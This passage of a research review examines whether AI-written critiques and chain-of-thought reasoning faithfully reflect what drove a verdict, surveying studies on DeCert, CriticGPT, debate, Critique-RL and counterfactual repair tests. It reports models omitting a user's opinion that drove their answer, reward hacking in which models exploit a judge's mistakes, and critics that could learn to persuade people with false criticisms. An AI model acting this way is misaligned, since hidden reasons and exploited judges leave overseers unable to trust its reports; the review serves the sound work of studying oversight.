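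The methods disagreed most on hints that invited the model to defer to someone's opinion. The phrase search with the panel accepted 97.3% of those explanations, while Sonnet accepted 53.9%. The gap arose mostly because models mentioned the opinion without treating it as a reason. The choice of method also changed how models ranked, with Qwen3.5-27B placing first of 12 under one method and seventh under another.

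*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether an explanation lets a reader predict what the model would have answered without a hint, instead of counting mentions of the hint. In one example, the hint is the user's opinion on a moral question. The model answers "no" because of that opinion, but its reasoning leaves the opinion out. After training, the model first gives reasons for "yes", then writes that it is deferring to the user and answers "no", so a reader can tell that it would otherwise have answered "yes".

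### Reasons that support a verdict

In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) ask the easier question of whether the reasons in a critique are good reasons for its verdict. Their method, DeCert, trains a generative reward model using labels that show which answer people preferred, without the written human reasons that some other methods need.

DeCert breaks a critique into separate claims and scores it on three properties, including soundness and coverage. Soundness is whether the evidence supports each claim and each conclusion follows from the claims before it. A conclusion can score no higher than its weakest premise. For coverage, another model lists up to six important issues in the comparison without seeing the critique, and DeCert measures how well the critique addresses them.

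The remaining property, decision support, is whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict. Each criterion has a weight. For general questions, the weights are 0.30 each for correctness and following instructions, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. A criterion counts as +1 if the critique establishes that the chosen answer is better on it, 0 if the answers tie and −1 if the other answer is better. If the critique establishes nothing about a criterion, DeCert assumes the worst case for the verdict.

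Suppose a critique shows only that its chosen answer is more correct and follows instructions better. If the other answer were better on everything else, the total would be 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.20. This is positive, so the critique's reasons are enough to support the verdict. If the critique had shown only that the chosen answer was more correct, the total would be 0.30 − 0.30 − 0.25 − 0.15 = −0.40, and its reasons would not be enough.

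DeCert rescales this total to between 0 and 1 and takes the geometric mean of the three scores, so a good score on one property cannot fully make up for a bad one on another. Sun and colleagues sampled eight judgments of each comparison. Cases where all eight picked the right answer can't be used to train on verdicts alone, but the team used them to train the model to prefer the judgment with the best reasons to the one with the worst.

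After training, the rate of conclusions that did not follow from the stated reasons fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. The critiques also matched human raters' reasons better, with average precision rising from 0.21 to 0.26, although the training used no human reasons. Sun and colleagues then edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important point of comparison. A Llama model trained with DeCert updated its assessment of that point 88.9% of the time, up from 64.5% before training.

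The editing test shows that the critique depends on the work it describes, but not that the verdict depends on the critique. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish how the model decides.

### Why logical support is not enough

DeCert's checks can miss when a critique doesn't reflect the reason for the verdict, as with the critic that marks down long texts. Its critique of the leaflet summary is true and fully justifies a low mark, but the critic gave that mark because of the summary's length, not the dose. Anyone can check logical support by reading the work, the critique and the verdict, but checking causal faithfulness also requires knowing what the critic would have decided about a different version of the work.

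A faithful critique can also be a bad argument. "A is better because it is longer" may accurately state the reason for a verdict, but DeCert would normally give it a low score. Training against such critiques might stop a model from relying on length, or only from mentioning it.

Some evidence suggests that DeCert changes more than the wording of critiques. After training, a Qwen model gave the same verdict whichever answer came first in 81.4% of comparisons, up from 67.9%, although the training did not target order. But order still seems to have affected many of the other verdicts. A critique can give sound reasons for whichever answer the order favoured. Models in the Tampered ML tests similarly praised or condemned the same detail depending on which design came first.

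In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for causes inside a model that was reviewing code for security flaws. They first trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity, whether its written reasoning identified a vulnerability. The classifier worked well, but this proved little because the model was rereading its own reasoning at the time, and a classifier that saw only the text did about as well.

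They then had the model review 59 pieces of code while they suppressed the internal signal that the classifier had picked out. The model's verdict changed on 15 of them, compared with 5 to 11 when the researchers suppressed random signals instead. This is causal evidence that the signal behind a stated reason can affect the verdict, though the difference is borderline (p = 0.051). Because the result combines many reviews, it cannot show whether the reason given in any one review was the real one.

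## How critiques change the judgments of those who read them

A critique can also change the human verdict it is supposed to explain. Suppose the rater of the leaflet summary reads critique C, about the clumsy sentence, before giving a mark. The rater had not noticed the sentence, but now finds it irritating and takes off a point. Fixing the sentence would restore the point, so its clumsiness is now a driving flaw, but only because the rater read C. A rater who agrees with a critique may therefore be agreeing with reasons they did not have until they read it.

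*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) describes this problem in systems where a model proposes a decision and a person corrects it. The person sees the model's decision before forming an opinion, and people under time pressure tend to believe it. Hiding the decision prevents this but leaves the person without help. Dietz prefers to have experts decide what information matters and to use the model only to check whether an answer contains it.

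Comparing raters who read a critique with raters who did not can show how much the critique changed their verdicts, but not whether it improved them. Critique A would also change this rater's mind, and that change would be an improvement because the dose is wrong.

### Finding flaws with and without help

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues compared raters who saw model-written critiques with raters who did not. All the raters looked at a summary of one aspect of a long text and listed as many flaws in the summary as they could, reading only as much of the text as they needed. Half of them also saw up to eight critiques, ranked by the model's own estimate of how likely each was to be valid. These raters could adopt a critique with one click and edit it.

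Raters without critiques found flaws in 54% of model-written summaries and gave an average score of 5.6 out of 7. Raters with critiques found flaws in 78% and gave an average of 4.9. The largest increase was in minor flaws, though raters also found more major and critical ones. Raters with critiques took about as long as those without, and edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted.

One published example shows how a critique can lead a rater to agree with it. A summary of a short story placed two coworkers at a "court". A rater who saw no critiques listed no flaws and gave the summary a 7. Another rater saw a critique pointing out that the coworkers worked at a golf course, listed the error as a flaw of medium severity, and gave the summary a 5. The critique was correct and probably lowered the second rater's score, but it played no part in the first rater's score.

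Raters also reported more flaws when they saw more critiques. In an earlier trial, they listed an average of 0.74 flaws without critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight. The critic was trained on critiques written by the same pool of raters, which may have made its suggestions easier for them to accept.

### Deliberately misleading summaries

The lower scores could mean that raters had noticed more real flaws or that they had accepted false criticisms. To find out which, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect, and describe the flaw. The same people later checked whether other raters had found it and whether those raters' other criticisms were valid.

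Raters who saw critiques found the deliberate flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for raters who did not. Their criticisms were valid about as often, 71% of the time with critiques and 73% without. It is therefore unlikely that raters adopted critiques indiscriminately, or that most of the extra flaws they reported were invented.

Raters who saw critiques listed more criticisms of every kind, and the published averages imply that the number of invalid ones they accepted rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. The check covered only summaries with a deliberate flaw, so it gives little information about how critiques affect verdicts on sound work. It also cannot show whether the raters took off the right number of points, since a person can accept a valid nitpick and then give it too much weight.

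Adopting a critique may also have no effect on the score. In one misleading summary, soldiers take a girl's mother, but in the original text they take her father. A rater who was shown critiques adopted one that pointed out this error, labelled the error critical, and still gave the summary 7 out of 7. This was probably a slip, but it shows why counting adopted critiques is a poor way to measure what drove the scores.

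Saunders and colleagues had first tried critiques on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. They treated the combined choices of five raters who saw no critiques as correct, then tested whether critiques helped a single rater match them. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement. The improvement from model-written critiques was small and could have been due to chance. The researchers dropped the task because it needed too much labelling.

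This abandoned experiment avoids the circularity better than the main one because the raters who set the standard had not read the critiques. If a critique persuaded a rater to change their verdict without identifying a real error, the rater's agreement with the group would have fallen. It would also have fallen if the critique revealed an error that all five had missed, so the design can't show whether critiques help raters catch such errors.

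### Answers that contractors had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues used CriticGPT to look for problems in answers from ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not code, although OpenAI had trained the critic on code. Whenever CriticGPT named a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, they decided that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

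The 24% figure covers only answers in which the critic had named a problem, and these were probably worse than average. This selection could explain the whole difference between 24% and 6%. Suppose that a second contractor, working without critiques, would mark down 6 of every 100 "flawless" answers, and that the critic names a problem in 25 of the 100, including all 6. Contractors who review those 25 would then mark down 6 of them, or 24%, even if they never read the critiques. (The 25 is invented, and the real critic surely missed some of the bad answers.) Any mixture of selection, real help and persuasion could also explain the difference, so it does not measure how much the critiques changed contractors' minds.

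A better test would use the answers in which the critic had named a problem and hide the critique from half of the reviewers. The difference between the two groups' judgments would show the effect of reading the critique.

McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and that consistent biases in the labels could make training worse. Raters who work alone make different mistakes, which partly cancel out in a large dataset. If raters all read critiques from the same critic, they may make the same mistakes, and a reward model will learn those mistakes.

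Reading the same critique may bring people's ratings closer together. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper based on the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only four people in each group, the narrower range could be chance. If the critique did cause it, then agreement between raters, usually a sign of reliable labels, means less when they have all read the same critique.

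### Convincing critiques that are wrong

*Show me the evidence* (2026) defines over-reliance on an AI system as accepting its output when it is wrong, or leaving a decision to it when one should not. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that models help people check claims "except when they are convincingly wrong", in the words of its full title.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In one version of the task, participants gave an initial verdict, questioned a single AI advocate, and then gave a final verdict. The researchers assigned the advocate a side to argue, which was correct about half the time.

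The most informative sessions are those in which the advocate disagreed with the participant's first verdict:

| Participant's first verdict | Advocate's position | Sessions | Participant switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 50.7% |

Correct arguments were more persuasive, but wrong ones still changed about half of the correct verdicts. Because most initial verdicts were correct, the advocate changed more verdicts from right to wrong (71) than from wrong to right (62), and accuracy in these sessions fell from 62.8% to 58.7%.

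These figures also show that a rater's agreement is only weak evidence that a critic is right. If a critic disagrees with a rater and is equally likely to be right or wrong, the rater's switching raises the chance that the critic is right from 50% to only 74.7 / (74.7 + 50.7), or about 60%.

A critic that must always name a flaw is in a similar position to these advocates, because it has to argue against sound work as well as bad. But most critics are not assigned a false position half the time, and a model may argue differently for a conclusion it reached itself. The switching rates are therefore better evidence that a wrong argument can mislead people than of how often critiques mislead them in practice.

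### Showing the evidence without the verdict

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that an explanation protects people from a system's mistakes when it makes the answer much easier to check. This suggests giving raters what they need to check the answer and leaving out the conclusion.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested how an AI assistant's output affected raters' judgments of whether single sentences from a chatbot's answers were accurate. For each sentence, the assistant had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Separate groups of raters, averaging about 72 people, saw different parts of this output. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and its verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time.

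| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the assistant was right | Raters' accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than without help |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Only the search results and quotations significantly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Reasoning with a verdict did not, because it helped most when the assistant was right and did the most harm when the assistant was wrong.

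The usual critique resembles the third row because it gives both an argument and its conclusion. An evidence-only version of critique A would place the leaflet's dose next to the summary's and let the rater draw the conclusion. The choice of lines would still influence the rater by directing attention to the dose and away from the length. Evidence-only critiques also work best for flaws that a quotation can prove, and no quotation can prove that an argument is badly organised.

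The benefit disappeared when Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment after the pool of raters had gained practice. Unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer helped, and the complete output with a verdict and confidence score made raters less accurate than having no help. A critique format that works for new raters therefore needs to be tested again once they have experience.

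### Arguments on both sides

Another way to limit over-reliance is to give the rater two opposing critiques. Jain and colleagues found that opposite verdicts didn't hurt raters when the assistant was wrong, but didn't help them when it was right either. They suggest that raters may have ignored the assistant.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 192 people answer difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model they could consult was usually but not always right. Half first read its arguments for both possible answers. These participants moved less towards the model's preferred answer, and they were more accurate when that answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this last analysis.

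Participants who read both arguments did not gain significantly more accuracy overall than the others. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others. The model alone was right on 75% of the questions, so resisting it sometimes meant rejecting a correct answer. In a second study, participants who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Giving people time and sources to check a claim therefore does not ensure that they will catch an error.

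### Does the truth persuade people better?

Debate extends the same idea. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Its supporters expect honest debaters to win because lying convincingly should be harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, a critique's effect on raters would be a reasonable sign of its quality, at least when an opponent has a chance to respond.

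Two experiments with people give this some support. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, while it went from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard a single advocate. Debate helped people with mainstream and sceptical views about equally. Participants with mainstream views changed a correct verdict to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of single-advocate sessions.

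*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate in experiments with 507 people, on scientific and technological subjects that few participants would know, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each participant judged only one debate. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a session with a single advocate.

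The improvement is less impressive than it looks because participants started below the 50% that guessing would achieve, so changing their minds at random would also have made them more accurate. Their final accuracy was only modestly above chance. More confident participants were right more often. Among participants who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who reported at least 85% confidence.

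Discussion did not improve accuracy. In groups of two to four people, accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after participants discussed it. Combining separate verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones, produced the highest accuracy, 65.3%. This is a reason to collect raters' verdicts before they discuss a critique.

The evidence against debate concerns how judges can be swayed. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether deliberate rhetorical strategies favour one side when the correct answer is known, and concludes that biases undermine the method. It points out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it. A debater can sway a judge by finding a better argument or by presenting a weak one more skilfully, and the judge's verdict doesn't show which happened.

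Even if raters always believed true critiques over false ones, those critiques would not necessarily identify the flaws that drive raters' own judgments. The more a critique corrects raters, the less their later judgments show about what they would have objected to without it.

### When models read the critiques

Developers also have models judge work after reading critiques. These experiments are cheaper, but their results may not apply to people. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Most of the other models without assigned beliefs showed no significant change.

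Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a weaker judge evaluate a stronger model's solutions to coding and logic problems. The critic agreed or disagreed with each solution. It helped in three of the five model-judge pairings tested, mainly by stopping the judge from approving wrong solutions. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable improvement.

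In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge checked much less once a critic was involved. It summarised the critic's disagreement instead of verifying it. Both conditions were missing in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

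Models can also abandon correct answers when a critique is wrong. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a model that correctly answered 17 to a geometry problem about counting circles. A reviewing model called the reasoning flawed and argued that the number must be smaller, and the first model changed its answer to 7. This case was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

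A critique's tone can matter as well. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) compared polite and authoritative critiques of models' reasoning. The authoritative tone made GPT-3.5 abandon more correct answers without improving accuracy. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and the best tone depended on the task.

Persuasiveness and apparent quality can also diverge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models debating subjective questions were more persuasive when they defended positions they already favoured, but in direct comparisons, arguments for positions they did not favour tended to receive higher quality ratings. Quality ratings therefore may not show how far a critique changes a verdict.

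Training can make these problems worse if it rewards a critic for winning. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models on mathematics through debates judged by a weaker model. Compared with ordinary training on a model's verdicts, this reduced reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving the task. But without constraints on the debaters, the critic could also learn to exploit the judge. A critic rewarded for changing human verdicts would have a similar incentive to learn which criticisms people accept, whether or not those criticisms are true.

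## Measuring faithfulness separately from helpfulness

Most evaluations of critiques measure usefulness, either by collecting opinions of the critique or by checking whether it leads to a better revision. They don't measure whether the critique identifies what drove a rater's verdict.

### Opinions and revisions

A model's critiques can score higher, for whatever reason, without the model being better at recognising wrong answers. In *MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 scored critiques of answers to questions about images. It compared each critique with a reference critique, which counted as 8 out of 10, and tended to give longer, more elaborate critiques higher scores. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL were about equally good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones (82.9% for the smaller and 83.4% for the larger), but the smaller version's critiques scored 8.2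 on average and the larger version's 6.9.

Revisions offer a firmer standard for judging critiques. In *RealCritic*, a model critiques a solution to a problem with a known answer, then writes a corrected solution. The critique counts as good if the corrected answer is right. A correct verdict alone is not enough. When graduate students examined a set of critiques of mathematics solutions, 81.3% of the critiques correctly judged whether the solution was right, but the students classed about a third of those as poor. Some called a wrong solution wrong without finding the actual error.

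The students were told to judge critiques with the wrong verdict much more leniently, classing them as poor only if they contradicted themselves. A critique that approved every step of a wrong solution, or consistently argued for an error that did not exist, therefore counted as good. The true share of poor critiques was probably higher than the reported 30%.

A revision can also succeed without any help from the critique. In RealCritic, the same model writes the critique and the correction, so a model that can solve the problem may just solve it again. The researchers built a check for this shortcut but left it out of the benchmark because 98% of a sample of 100 critiques followed the required procedure. But following the procedure does not show that the correction depended on the critique. A better control would have the model also correct the same solution without a critique, and credit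 the critique only with the difference in success rate.

A critique can improve the work without naming a flaw that drove the rater's judgment. Suppose a critique of the leaflet summary says only "check this against the leaflet and the instructions". A capable reviser would correct the dose and cut the text to 100 words, and the critique would get full credit without naming either flaw. Critique A, about the dose, would also get credit if the standard is a safe summary, although the dose did not affect the original rater's mark.

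### Critics that learn from revisions

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of training a critic by rewarding it for successful revisions. One model answers a mathematics problem, the critic judges the answer and gives feedback, and the first model revises its answer. The answer key determines the critic's reward but is never shown to the critic.

They tried three rewards. One depended on whether the revised answer was right, and another on whether it was better than the first answer. Both made the critic too cautious, so it spoiled fewer right answers but did not become much better at getting wrong ones corrected. The third reward gave 1 point when a wrong answer became right and only 0.2 when a right answer stayed right. This made the critic too aggressive, so it got more wrong answers corrected but did little to protect right ones. Each reward made the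 critic better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other.

Xi and colleagues therefore split training into two stages. The first rewards the critic only for judging the original answer correctly. The second rewards successful revisions, but keeps a smaller reward for correct judgments and penalises the critic for drifting too far from its first-stage behaviour. The table shows results for a small Qwen model on a standard set of mathematics problems.

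| Critic | Right answers after revision | Critic's accuracy in judging the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | Not applicable |
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Retroformer, rewarded for revisions | 44.5% | 65.1% |
| CTRL, rewarded for revisions | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Two-stage training | 48.6% | 82.8% |

The two critics rewarded only for revisions led to slightly better revisions than the critic before reinforcement learning, but were hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In another test, an outside check identified the wrong answers, so the critics only had to give useful feedback. The share of right answers then rose to 48.2% with Retroformer, 50.2% with CTRL and 53.3% with two-stage training. Each critic's poor judgment had therefore made its feedback look less useful than it was.

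A critic can judge answers correctly and still be unfaithful. An answer key, rather than human verdicts, determined which of these answers were right. The first stage also rewards only the judgment, so a critic could earn the reward while giving the wrong reasons, as generative reward models do when they learn from verdicts alone.

### Repairing one flaw at a time

Measuring faithfulness directly requires verdicts that the critique could not have influenced. Testers would first list the flaws in a piece of work and have raters score it without seeing any critique. For each flaw, an editor would then make a version that fixes only that flaw. New raters would each score just one version, so that nobody could work out which change was being tested.

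The weight of a flaw is the mean rise in score when an editor repairs it:

weight of flaw i = mean score with flaw i repaired − mean score of the original.

A critique's coverage is the share of the total weight that it names:

coverage = weight of the flaws the critique names / weight of all the listed flaws.

The list should include flaws found by several critics and by people. If it omits a flaw that drives human judgments, the total omits it too, and every critique's coverage looks too high. If the critic, rather than people, scored the versions, the scores would measure how faithful the critic is to its own verdict.

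For the leaflet summary, suppose raters use a scale from 1 to 7, and most ordinary raters overlook the doubled dose but a few notice it. The experts are pharmacists. All the numbers are invented.

| Version | Ordinary raters | Rise | Experts | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | | 2.0 | |
| Length repaired | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Dose repaired | 3.4 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Clumsy sentence repaired | 3.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0 |

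For ordinary raters, the weights add up to 2.5. B mentions the length, so it covers 2.0 / 2.5, or 80%. A mentions the dose and covers 16%, and C mentions the clumsy sentence and covers 4%. D claims that the alcohol warning is missing and covers 0%.

If the experts' marks measure the summary's quality, a revision based on A improves it by 3.0 points and one based on B by only 0.5. A is therefore more helpful, while B is more faithful to ordinary raters. But for experts, A covers 86% of the weight (3.0 / 3.5), so a coverage figure means little without a description of the raters.

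Coverage alone would reward a critic for listing everything. A critique that combined A, B, C and D would cover 100%, even though one of its four points is invented and another is a nitpick. The test should also report the share of invented flaws and the share of nitpicks. A valid flaw should count as a nitpick only if it carries little weight for both experts and ordinary raters. Otherwise, the doubled dose would count as a nitpick whenever ordinary raters failed to notice it.

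Testers need a separate experiment to measure persuasiveness, in which they randomly show or withhold a critique while raters score the original summary. Suppose the average mark is 3.0 without a critique, 2.1 with critique A and 2.4 with critique D. A lowers the mark by 0.9, and D lowers it by 0.6 even though D is false. Testers must not use these marks to calculate the weights, because a persuasive critique would then raise its own coverage.

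### Studies that edit and rejudge

Researchers have already run parts of this test. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the visit had been different. A crowdworker might turn praise for the food into a complaint, or remove any mention of the food, without changing the comments on service, ambiance and noise. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five crowdworkers then rated the overall sentiment of each text from one to five stars.

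| Aspect | Rise when a complaint becomes praise | Rise when the complaint is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 stars | 1.37 stars |
| Service | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.48 |

These figures are weights as the repair test defines them. If the food and service were both bad, a critique that blamed a low rating only on the service would have much lower coverage than one that named the food. But the raters judged how satisfied the reviewer sounded, not how good the review was, so the results don't show what drives verdicts on the quality of an answer or a summary. They do show that people can make such edits on a large scale and that the edits clearly affect other people's ratings.

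*MCCE* (2024) used such data to test a method for explaining models. It describes CEBaB as the only known dataset with human-verified edited texts of this kind.

Abraham and colleagues also tested methods that estimate how an edit would change a language model's rating without making the edit. Most did no better than a simple baseline, which found a different review with the desired combination of praise and complaints and compared the model's ratings of the two reviews. The models were small and are now old, but the result is a reason to be wary of replacing the edits with estimates.

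In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of reward models' scores by editing the answers being scored. They gave a language model two answers and told it which one a reward model had scored higher. The language model named qualities that might explain the difference, such as "provides a step-by-step explanation". Another model then added a named quality to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passed if adding the quality raised the reward model's score and removing it lowered the score.

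The results of these edits show which explanations are right, so they can also serve as training data. He and colleagues trained explainers to prefer explanations that passed both edits over ones that did not. For one reward model, this increased the share that passed from 32.3% to 48.4% with the best explainer. Passing is a fairly weak standard because any change in the right direction counts, however small. A quality that barely matters can therefore pass, but the repair test would give it a low weight.

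Some of the failures may come from the editing. GPT-4o's explanations passed each single-edit test less than half of the time, which is worse than would be expected if the edits had random effects. The low pass rate would make sense if the results count cases where the rewriting model could not make a suitable edit as failures.

He and colleagues used the explanations to find qualities that raised a reward model's score without making an answer better, such as padding and formal wording. They wrote bad answers with these qualities and trained the reward model to still score the good ones higher. On a test of resistance to such tricks, one reward model improved from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 76.2%, so the explanations accounted for only part of the gain. Still, this use requires a critique to be faithful to the model, because a list of the answers'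 real faults would not have revealed that the reward model rewarded padding.

### Repairs that change something else

The weights can be wrong if a repair changes more than the flaw it targets. He and colleagues publish an example involving the question "Why are waves always on land?" The explainer's hypothesis was that the reward model gave a higher score to an answer that invited the user to specify the type of wave. The editing model added such an invitation to the lower-scoring answer, and the score rose by 2.5 points. But the invitation replaced an irrelevant question about whether there are water waves on the moon, so some of the rise may have come from removing that question. Deleting a similar invitation from the higher-scoring answer lowered its score by only 0.3 points.

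People also notice unintended changes. In *PatchWrite* (2026), two tools repaired the same planted defect in manuscripts, but one also changed a number from 12 to 16. Both raters preferred the other tool's version in all 16 pairs. This is weak evidence, because one rater was an author of the study and the instructions stressed that facts must not change.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for some of these changes. GPT-4o fixed typing errors even when told to change only one thing, such as the tone, so comparing the original with the rewrite would measure the effect of both changes together. *RATE* therefore rewrites the text a second time to restore the original tone, and compares the two rewrites. Neither contains the typing errors, so the difference should reflect the tone alone.

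The researchers checked this by testing whether starting with a vowel, which should not matter, affected a film review's score. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel. A reward model scored one such review −7.6. Rewriting its opening to start with a consonant also removed the errors and raised the score to −5.6. Judging by that comparison alone, starting with a vowel seems to lower the score by two points. When the researchers had the opening rewritten again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so the opening letter had made no difference.

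For the leaflet summary, an editor would correct the dose and then put the wrong dose back into the corrected version. The weight would be the difference between those two versions:

weight = mean score of the repaired version − mean score after restoring the flaw.

Reber and colleagues prove that this gives the right answer on average under two main assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the edit, and their effect on the score must not depend on the quality under study. The first assumption is doubtful for length. A model that shortens a summary may drop useful details, and when it lengthens the summary again, it may add padding instead of restoring them.

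The method has still been useful for studying length. When Reber and colleagues compared the average scores of long and short answers, length seemed to raise the scores from several reward models substantially. The effect was much smaller with double rewrites. They suggest that much of the apparent effect comes from other qualities that long answers tend to have.

An editor that keeps revising until the verdict changes could also undermine the repair test, because the successful edit might do much more than repair the flaw that the critique named. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, had a model edit a text repeatedly until a classifier changed its label. On news articles, one version of this method changed the label 97.5% of the time, compared with 41.6% for a method that edited only once. But the repeatedly edited texts were less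 like the originals, with an average similarity of 0.46 instead of 0.71, where 1 means the same. The editor should therefore finish each repair before anyone scores it.

### Flaws that depend on one another

Repairing one flaw at a time fails when careful raters mark the leaflet summary down if either the dose or the length is wrong. Suppose they give it 6 if both are right and 3 otherwise. Repairing only one flaw leaves the rating at 3, so both weights are zero. Their total is then also zero, which makes coverage undefined.

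Shapley values, from game theory, are a standard way to divide credit in such cases. Testers consider every order in which an editor could repair the flaws, record how much each repair adds each time, and average the results for each flaw. Whether the editor starts with the dose or the length, the first repair adds 0 points and the second adds 3. Each flaw therefore has a Shapley value of (0 + 3) / 2 = 1.5, and together they account for the full rise of 3 points.

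A critique that named only the dose would now cover 50%. That reasonably measures how much of the explanation the critique gives, but it could mislead a writer, because fixing the dose alone would not raise the mark. The test should therefore also report which combinations of repairs changed the verdict.

Computing Shapley values requires a version of the work for every combination of repairs, which means 8 versions for three flaws and 1,024 for ten. Testers could first try one extra version with every flaw repaired. If ordinary raters gave it about 5.5, the individual weights of 2.0, 0.4 and 0.1 would add up to the whole rise from 3.0, which would suggest that the flaws do not interact much. If they gave it 6.5, the repairs would be worth more together than separately.

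### Disagreement and cost

An average can hide differences between raters. The dose's weight of 0.4 could mean that every rater cared slightly about it, or that one in ten noticed it and would have given 4 points more for a correct dose, while the other nine saw no difference. In the second case, A is an excellent explanation of only a few verdicts. Each rater sees only one version, so the test cannot measure the effect on each person directly. But testers can compare the spread of scores between versions, or calculate separate weights for groups whose earlier verdicts differed.

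Some repairs, such as turning a bulleted list into paragraphs, will please one group of raters and annoy another. The two effects can cancel, giving a weight near zero to something that strongly influences both groups. If the average rating falls after a repair, the weight is negative, and raters on average like the supposed flaw. Including negative weights in the total could push a critique's coverage above 100%, so testers should report them separately.

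The test also needs many raters. Suppose individual marks typically differ from the average by about 1.5 points, and 50 people score each version. The standard error of a weight is then

1.5 × √(2 / 50) = 0.3.

This is precise enough to show that length matters, since its weight is 2.0, but the dose's weight of 0.4 could easily be due to chance. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take 450 raters for each version, or 1,800 verdicts on one short summary. Pooling many summaries with the same kind of flaw, as CEBaB did with restaurant reviews, reduces the number of verdicts needed for each summary. But pooling gives the average weight of a wrong dose or excessive length, which may not apply to a particular summary.

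Testing models is far cheaper than testing people. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, and a reward model can score the results almost for free. Testers could use a reward model to pick out the flaws that seem to matter, then test those with human raters. This would miss flaws that influence people but not the reward model, so they should also test a random sample of the remaining flaws with human raters.

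### Flaws with no clean repair

An editor can correct a wrong dose by changing one word. A confused argument may need a full rewrite, and any rise in the mark could then come from the better prose as much as from the clearer reasoning. If a paper lacks an experiment, an editor would have to run the experiment or make up its results. Asking raters to imagine the experiment had been done would bring back the problem of stated reasons, because they would be guessing how their judgment would change.

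The CEBaB results show a related difficulty. Turning a complaint about food into praise raised the rating by 1.84 stars, while removing the complaint raised it by 1.37. The complaint has no single weight because its measured effect depends on the alternative it is compared with. For service, the choice of alternative hardly mattered. A critique that mentions "bad food" does not specify an alternative, so testers would have to choose one and report it.

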